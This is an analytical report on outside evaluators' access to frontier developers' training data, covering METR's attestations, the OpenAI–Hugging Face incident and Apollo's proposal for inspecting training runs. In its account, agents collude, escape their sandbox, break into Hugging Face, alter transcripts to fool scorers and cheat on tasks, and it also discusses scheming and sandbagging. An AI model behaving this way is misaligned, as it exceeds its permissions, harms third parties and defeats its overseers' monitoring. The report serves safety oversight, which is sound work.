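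New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar pattern. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the law's main duties as publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires a developer to show its training records to an auditor.

Illinois goes further by requiring frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year under SB 315, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to do so and gives 2028 as the starting date. The law also has rules on accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results. Transparency Coalition mentions no right to training or alignment data among them.

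The information auditors in Illinois can obtain will probably depend on what each company promises in its safety framework, because their main job is to check whether the company follows the law and its own safety procedures. If a framework relies on filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, auditors can reasonably ask how much the filter removed and how the company measured this. If it relies on monitoring the model's chain of thought, auditors can argue that their check is incomplete unless they know whether any grader saw the reasoning during training. But if a framework relies only on tests of the finished model, auditors would struggle to justify a request for preference data. A company that promised less about its training would therefore face fewer questions about it. Illinois could prevent this by requiring every framework to cover a short list of data items.

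California may settle the matter through its rules for auditors. In 2026 it enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will convene working groups on auditing standards, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Depending on how the state defines an audit, this could also affect academics who test models without the developer's permission. The working groups could make access to graders and scored rollouts part of a proper audit, which AB 2013 did not do.

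## Written assurances from developers to METR

None of these laws clearly gives outside evaluators a right to see alignment data, so evaluators have to ask developers for information about it. METR, a nonprofit that tests new models for dangerous abilities, has often asked developers for written statements about training instead of the data itself. In such a statement, called an attestation, the developer tells the evaluator that something is true without supplying the evidence.

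### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

In its main test, METR gives an AI agent software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" would be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging, or if the developer knew a much better way to run the model.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it used an AI monitor to search the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The search would prove little if training had taught the model to leave such signs out. METR couldn't tell this from the model, so it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

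The answers covered how capable OpenAI expected the model to be, what pressures training had put on it, how to get its best performance, and what it had access to. Sato, who works at METR, said the public report left out the checklist's specific language and some details about it, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions.

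The statement "We did not train against the chain of thought" could mean that no grader ever saw the reasoning, or only that nobody told a grader to penalise it. The accidental exposures of reasoning to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI would contradict the first meaning but not necessarily the second.

METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and this time published a summary of the answers. The first two columns of the table paraphrase that summary, and the third lists records that auditors could use to test each answer.

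| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not push the model to hide information or otherwise mislead METR | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities; training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | What graders saw and rewarded; scored rollouts; fine-tuning examples |
| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute; there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Compute records; earlier checkpoints |
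| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts them; OpenAI shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Internal test results |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage safety work or security | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversee its security-critical actions | Logs of internal use |
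| METR's upper limit for the next six months is reasonable | Confidential | Probably dates of internal deployment |

METR states that it did not verify these answers and assumed they were true. Its search for sandbagging depended heavily on the answer in the first row. METR examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming.

The published answers don't cover contamination. METR cited the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to support its findings, but added that it expected the model had trained directly on similar tasks. With one more question on the checklist, METR could have had the developer's answer instead of guessing.

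METR sent the checklist on 5 November and had OpenAI's answers to the most critical parts five days later. Getting access to training records would almost certainly have taken longer than the two weeks METR had for the whole evaluation.

### The questionnaire for four companies

The GPT-5 evaluation encouraged METR to assess whole companies instead of single models, according to METR's next *Progress Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. The report's executive summary does not list training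 data among what they shared.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve that report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. This was a clear improvement on some of METR's earlier evaluation reports, which had needed approval.

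Other terms favoured the companies. Any company could leave without public notice any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this publicly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR says it made these compromises because it needs good relationships with the companies to get access, though it doesn't accept payment for this work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The public report is therefore a poor guide to which of the four companies trained its models most carefully.

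### GPT-5.6 Sol and training against the chain of thought

In June 2026, METR reused the questionnaire for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims and gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning.

METR needed this information partly because its own test had largely failed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

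METR nevertheless found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI detected such incidents and told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. It credited OpenAI's practices of not training against the chain of thought, monitoring its internal use of models extensively, and sharing incidents with METR. Training against the chain of thought can teach a model to hide bad intentions, as Google's accidental penalty did.

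METR's argument is reasonable, but catching a model that misbehaves openly is only weak evidence that a company would catch one that hides its misbehavior well. The argument also depends on OpenAI's policy having worked throughout training. METR's published summary mentions the policy but doesn't describe any check of what the graders received. OpenAI had a similar aim for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but a grader still saw some of that model's reasoning.

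METR also warned that better behaviour in a future model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring rather than improved. METR called this "impossible to validate" through traditional testing before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A test of the finished model can produce the same clean result in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how the misbehaviour disappeared, for example whether OpenAI fixed the tasks that rewarded cheating or trained the model on cases its monitor had caught.

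This has become one of METR's main requests. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and "whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment". For that, an evaluator would need more than a yes or no from the developer, and would want to know what each grader saw and penalised, whether detected incidents became training examples, and how earlier checkpoints behaved.

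OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, recommends that evaluators report the claim they tested, the model's tools and budget, and their checks for problems such as contamination and sandbagging. Its recommendations don't include reporting what the developer rewarded in training, and it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. OpenAI does say that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces since GPT-5.

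### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report

In early 2026, Anthropic instead wrote its own argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and METR criticised it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of an internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR rated the information "sufficient" for all 14 claims it assessed on that measure, but found significant issues with the reasoning for seven of 15 claims. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

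METR used "sufficient" narrowly, asking whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and whether Anthropic could easily resolve any ambiguity by sharing more. A claim could pass without METR seeing the training records behind it. The private answers changed METR's view on several points, some of them directly about training.

| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's review |
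|---|---|---|
| Changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 | Details that METR did not publish | METR doubted that Opus 4.5's good behaviour said much about Opus 4.6 |
| Whether RL environments rewarded power-seeking | More results from an automated scan and from human review; the scan had failed for 4 percent of environments | A significant issue became a minor one |
| Fewer refusals to help with AI safety research | The cause of the change | METR withdrew an objection |
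| A test of completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed | Flaws in the experiments; the model probably does worse than reported | METR worried slightly less about this ability and slightly more about errors in other experiments |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | The model generally reasons openly about it | METR withdrew an objection |
| The model's tendency to acquire API keys (credentials for online services) | More details, and that the tendency has no clear source | METR kept it on a list of misaligned behaviour |

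The first row shows why an evaluator should ask even when the developer's public argument sounds convincing. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good alignment. The private details made METR less willing to accept this.

The scan of RL environments is the closest METR came to the alignment data. Anthropic had a language model estimate how far each environment encouraged power-seeking, and METR thought Anthropic should ask the model more explicitly about the incentives that the scoring created. This gap is important because a harmless-looking task can still have a grader that rewards the wrong thing. The scan also failed on 4 percent of the environments, which could matter if these tended to be the most complicated ones. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of the unscanned environments, which reassured METR. METR recommended that Anthropic use several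 different models for such scans and have people verify the results.

In other cases METR accepted a statement where the developer could easily have provided a sample. Anthropic could have shared some transcripts of the model cheating on impossible tasks, which would have let METR judge for itself how openly the model reasoned about the cheating.

Questions also can't uncover a problem that the developer hasn't noticed. METR's review doesn't mention Anthropic's accidental exposure of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward function, and Anthropic may not have known about it at the time.

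### What an attestation is worth

An attestation takes little effort and lets a developer keep its data and methods secret. It also commits the developer to a claim, so someone inside the company has to check whether it is true. That check can be useful in itself. While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

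A simple calculation shows how much an unverified statement can add. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is hiding its abilities, then reads some of its reasoning and finds nothing suspicious. A model that was hiding its abilities would pass this check 20 percent of the time, or 95 percent of the time if training had suppressed the revealing remarks. A model with nothing to hide would always pass. The developer states that training suppressed nothing, and q is the chance that this is wrong. The chance that a hiding model passes is

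h = 0.20(1 − q) + 0.95q

and the chance that the model is hiding its abilities, given that it passed, is

0.05h / (0.05h + 0.95)

The chance falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent if the statement is certainly true, to 1.4 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that the statement is wrong, and to 2.9 percent if there is a 50 percent chance that it is wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show that an attestation can be useful even when it might be wrong.

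The evaluator has little basis for estimating q. Deliberate lies are probably rare, since many employees would know about them and the damage would be severe if they were discovered. Honest mistakes are more likely, as the accidental exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI show. A brief exposure would usually suppress much less than the calculation assumes, but the evaluator would need to know how brief it was.

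A developer could make an attestation much more useful by stating how it checked the claim. "We searched the inputs of every grader and found no reasoning" is stronger than "we do not train on the reasoning", and it reveals little more about the company's methods. The evaluator could then test the claim by asking for 100 random grader inputs. Publishing the exact wording would also let outsiders compare it with the developer's later disclosures.

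METR already directly tests some claims about monitoring. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own description of those systems presumably would not have mentioned these vulnerabilities. METR has published no comparable test of a developer's claims about its graders.

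### The dispute over publication rights

The public can benefit from an evaluator's findings only if the evaluator can publish them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had been seeking significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

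According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

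These replies describe more freedom than METR had under its earlier agreements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. They had informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could veto publication altogether, although METR had worked with the company before. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, so the terms may have improved by October.

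The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable, and METR supports letting developers check for them. But a secret can also be important evidence about risk, as another person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters. After Anthropic checked the Opus 4.6 review, for example, METR reworded one point to reveal less about how scale and training had changed since Opus 4.5. Readers learned that METR considered the changes potentially significant, but not what they were.

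METR has still published serious criticism of a company that gives it access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. But when a developer can block a report, outsiders can't treat a lack of critical reports as good news unless they know which evaluations took place. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report while the work was under way. This safeguard, which METR's pilot lacked, meant that people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

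## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer. Each was supposed to work alone without internet access, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

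METR had earlier used questionnaires to collect developers' answers about their models. After this incident, OpenAI let outsiders read the models' actions and reasoning directly, but not their training records.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises at the end of July, but it invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

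OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July. Nearly all the records that the investigators read begin on that date. The two sides agreed on seven questions, the last at OpenAI's request.

| Question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| 1. Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol |
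| 2. What instructions did they have? | To break into a test program using one specified flaw; later, requests from other agents |
| 3. What happened, and in what order? | Agents set up the main message board on 8 July; most of those using it had joined the attack by the afternoon of 11 July; many stopped running early on 12 July |
| 4. What was their reasoning? | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but expected it to help the group cheat |
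| 5. Did they conceal their actions? | At least 20 percent showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, in order to fool an automated scorer |
| 6. Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| 7. Did the test itself contribute? | Yes; many tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

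The investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full chain of thought. These records came from a test, and the agreement did not cover the equivalent records from training, the scored rollouts.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simpler search for any contact with the board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in the set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a developer supplies two sets of records that should agree. But it works only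 for agents that wrote to the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and without transcripts from those that never found the board, the investigators had little basis for working out how the others differed.

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

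OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which a reader interested in the cause would want to know. The investigators also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

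### An OpenAI model as the reader of the logs

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its descriptions also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and one made a plainly deceptive act sound much more innocent than it was.

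GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the method unacceptable if models really are scheming together, because it would then fail when it matters most. The investigators respond that nobody could have read so much material in six days. That is true and explains why they used a model, but not why they used one involved in the incident. OpenAI would understandably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor's model, but it could have run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines. The investigators could then have compared the two models' answers on a sample.

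### What the transcripts established

The evidence about what the agents did is strong. The messages and transcripts came from separate records and largely agreed, and Hugging Face's account supports the date the agents lost access.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable because some agents had learned to make a command appear to do one thing while it did another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded a false output. But an auditor who read only OpenAI's sentence might assume that every result in the logs came from the command shown beside it.

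The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker because it comes mostly from their written reasoning. Anthropic learned how misleading such reasoning can be from four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they regularly wrote in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased and that its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong.

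One reason for the change was an experiment called resampling. Researchers restarted a model partway through the transcript, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when they made the evidence that the target was real clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. METR and Redwood could not do this with OpenAI's research model, so their account of its motives relies on the kind of evidence that first misled Anthropic.

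### What they could not establish about its origin

The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI could correct it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Some agents tried to alter the record of their actions to hide their cheating but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators suggest that the models may have learned in training that graders ignore the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to keep out of training. They add that the agents could have got the idea elsewhere, such as from the published paper on the test. A list of what each grader had seen would help to decide between these explanations.

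An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue it.

The agreement also did not cover whether the research model had passed anything on to OpenAI's products, for instance by writing training data for them. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions specialised internal models that produced some of its data, but does not name them. OpenAI quarantined the research model after the incident, so any such use probably came earlier. OpenAI could resolve this by stating whether the research model was used in this way.

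### OpenAI's account of how training contributed

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the outside investigation. METR had not seen the report beforehand and did not check its claims. The report covers training in much more depth than the investigators could.

According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month they were also sharing ways to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The research model was trained while this first message board existed.

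OpenAI then used automated monitors to search the reasoning in its past training runs and found cases where cheating had earned a reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the hidden original and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its environment to change the time and also received a positive reward.

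This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

Broken tasks are especially hazardous under a reward formula like Olmo 3's, where A_i is an attempt's reward minus the average. If one of eight attempts at an impossible task cheats successfully, its A_i is 0.875 and each honest attempt's is −0.125. If nobody cheats, every A_i is zero. An impossible task with a simple pass-or-fail grader can therefore teach a model only to cheat. OpenAI may use a different formula, but any method that favours higher-scoring attempts has this problem. One remedy is to reward a model for reporting that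 a task is broken. OpenAI did this in training GPT-5 and now plans to do more of it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the research model did in July. This caution is appropriate. A model that becomes more capable during training will find more weaknesses in its environment, so probing could increase even if it was seldom rewarded. OpenAI gives examples of rewarded cheating but doesn't say how often cheating was rewarded, and its graph of probing covers only part of one training run.

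The test conditions also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These findings help explain when the model misbehaved, but not why it was inclined to break into other companies' systems when it got stuck.

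OpenAI and the outside investigators also differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI mostly describes them as searching for solutions. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had the answer and wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's summary describes this behaviour too, but treats it as a reason for the agents' persistence. The difference affects what to look for in the training data, because a search for looked-up answers would find different episodes from a search for attempts to deceive a grader.

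### What a root-cause investigation needs

Shortly before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks independent researchers would need:

1. the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
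2. complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked
3. interviews with staff
4. classifiers run over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training
5. for the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In its six days at OpenAI, it had the interviews and most of the transcripts, and it could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model. It did neither of the last two steps.

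The classifiers in item 4 are language models with written instructions to look for a certain kind of behaviour. Counts alone would not be enough to identify a cause, so an investigator would also want the date, task type and reward for each episode. If the model learned to probe its environment because probing was rewarded, episodes of probing should have scored better than other attempts at the same task, and probing should then have become more common. If the model was merely becoming more capable, probing should have increased even in kinds of task where it never raised the reward. If probing came from an earlier stage of training, it should have been common from the first steps of reinforcement learning.

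Anthropic made a similar count for the biased reasoning in its own incidents. It found examples in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent during training. Anthropic concluded that its training tasks did not directly encourage biased reasoning, but it found no definitive root cause. The behaviour could still have come from pretraining or fine-tuning, and a count of reinforcement learning attempts would not show that.

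Classifiers on this scale also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Break-ins are relatively easy to recognise, but cheating would be harder to count because, as OpenAI points out, developers sometimes want a clever shortcut.

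Even a good count shows only that rewards and behaviour rose together, so establishing a cause requires retraining the model. For the July incident, the developer could retrain the research model in three ways, then give each version impossible tasks and a chance to communicate. The table shows the share of agents expected to break out under each explanation.

| Change before retraining | If rewarded cheating was the main cause | If collaboration training was the main cause | If test conditions were the main cause |
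|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or remove the broken tasks | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the collaboration training | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Make both changes | Large fall | Large fall | Little change |

The third version matters because either kind of training might have been enough on its own. If so, neither of the first two changes would make much difference, and an investigator without the third version would wrongly blame the test.

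Such experiments are harder for reinforcement learning than for the fixed datasets that Goodfire edited. The model produces its own attempts as it trains, and each training step affects what it tries next, so deleting the bad attempts from the records would not show how the run would have gone without them. The developer would have to return to an early checkpoint, repair the tasks and repeat the training, preferably several times to allow for chance. For a frontier model, this would be extremely expensive, and only the developer could do it. A smaller model trained on the same tasks would be much cheaper but might never become capable enough to find the cheats.

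An experiment can also add training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models became notably better aligned when their pretraining text contained more synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. Such results are useful for finding a remedy, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, since a treatment can work without reversing whatever produced the problem.

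The right remedy may still depend on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this point about an agent that takes a destructive action. A simple filter that asks the user for approval may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was deliberately subverting its developer will find a way round it. OpenAI's plan to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions should help if the agents were too willing to follow their peers, but it would do little about an agent that had learned from its own rewards to break out alone.

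### Anthropic's employee-level access for METR

Anthropic gave METR better terms than OpenAI did. In an agreement announced in September, METR got eight weeks to investigate the four Claude incidents, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, a clear improvement on the fixed dates at OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR's staff.

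Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" for assessing the company's risks more generally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

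It is less clear whether this access covers training and alignment data. Anthropic says training information is too commercially sensitive to publish and offers evaluators deep access instead, which implies that METR can see at least some of it. But the terms Сизов describes do not mention datasets, graders or scored rollouts, and an employee's access to a company's tools does not always include its most closely guarded data. METR could clear this up by listing the kinds of training records it was able to open.

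The written terms on publication have improved. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement but followed the older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the result. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

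A later assessment with much deeper access had the opposite outcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a far broader scope than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The reason for the difference is unclear.

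METR disclosed the redactions and described what kinds of evidence they affected, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They could not have known this under some of METR's earlier agreements. Details of training data could also help competitors, so Anthropic would probably redact them for the same reason. METR might then learn exactly which tasks had rewarded a bad habit but be able to tell the public only that it had found a cause.

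*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions that closer access also raises doubts about independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops depends on it operationally. People who share an office with the staff they are assessing may also become reluctant to criticise them. The investigators at OpenAI admitted to weighing such relationships after only six days.

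Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, METR is present by agreement rather than by legal authority.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. (Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.) Repeatable tests would also ease concerns about evaluators' independence. If METR ran a classifier over Anthropic's training data, a second evaluator could apply the same instructions to the same records and check whether the counts agreed, without relying on METR's judgement or its independence from Anthropic.

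## A proposal to inspect training runs from inside the developer

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents only after those agents had broken into another company's systems. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, proposes that outsiders routinely inspect the training of frontier models. It came out six days before the break-in began. An assessment would cover the checkpoints, fine-tuning examples, RL environments, rewards, and rollouts from the stages after pretraining, as well as what the developer did when something looked wrong.

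### Why a finished model might hide what an earlier checkpoint showed

Meinke is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model can pass testing only if it judges well when to misbehave and testers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do outside the tests.

The case for inspecting models during training rests on two premises. One is that a model learning to scheme will show signs of it at some point in the process. Meinke thinks scheming is most likely to arise through long reinforcement learning, in which a model finds that it scores better by doing what its graders want than by openly pursuing its own goal. At first the model has to reason this through in its chain of thought. It will also sometimes misjudge whether it is being observed.

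The other premise is that these signs fade. Training punishes the misbehaviour that graders notice, which makes the model more cautious. A model that has used the same line of reasoning thousands of times may no longer need to write it out, and a length penalty like DeepSeek's discourages it from doing so. Training a model to sound harmless may also change how it words its reasoning, even if no grader reads that reasoning.

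Apollo Research describes itself as "very uncertain" about this. Meinke puts the chance that both premises hold at more than about 50 percent, apparently assuming that scheming arises. Meinke is less sure that signs of scheming fade from the reasoning than that they fade from the behaviour. If scheming emerged without any visible sign, inspecting the training run would not help either.

The July incident supports the first premise, because OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes during training in May, two months before the break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and says that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the incident. A pre-release test would have missed the research model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. But that model was still breaking out fairly openly in July, so the incident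 doesn't show warning signs fading.

Google's accidental penalty is the best evidence on whether the signs fade, and it only partly supports Meinke. In that small run, the signs faded only when the grader could see the reasoning, so training alone did not hide them. Meinke also points out that GPT-5.6 mentions being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did on one of Apollo's test suites, perhaps because it now recognises tests so easily that it does so without mentioning them. That is possible, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

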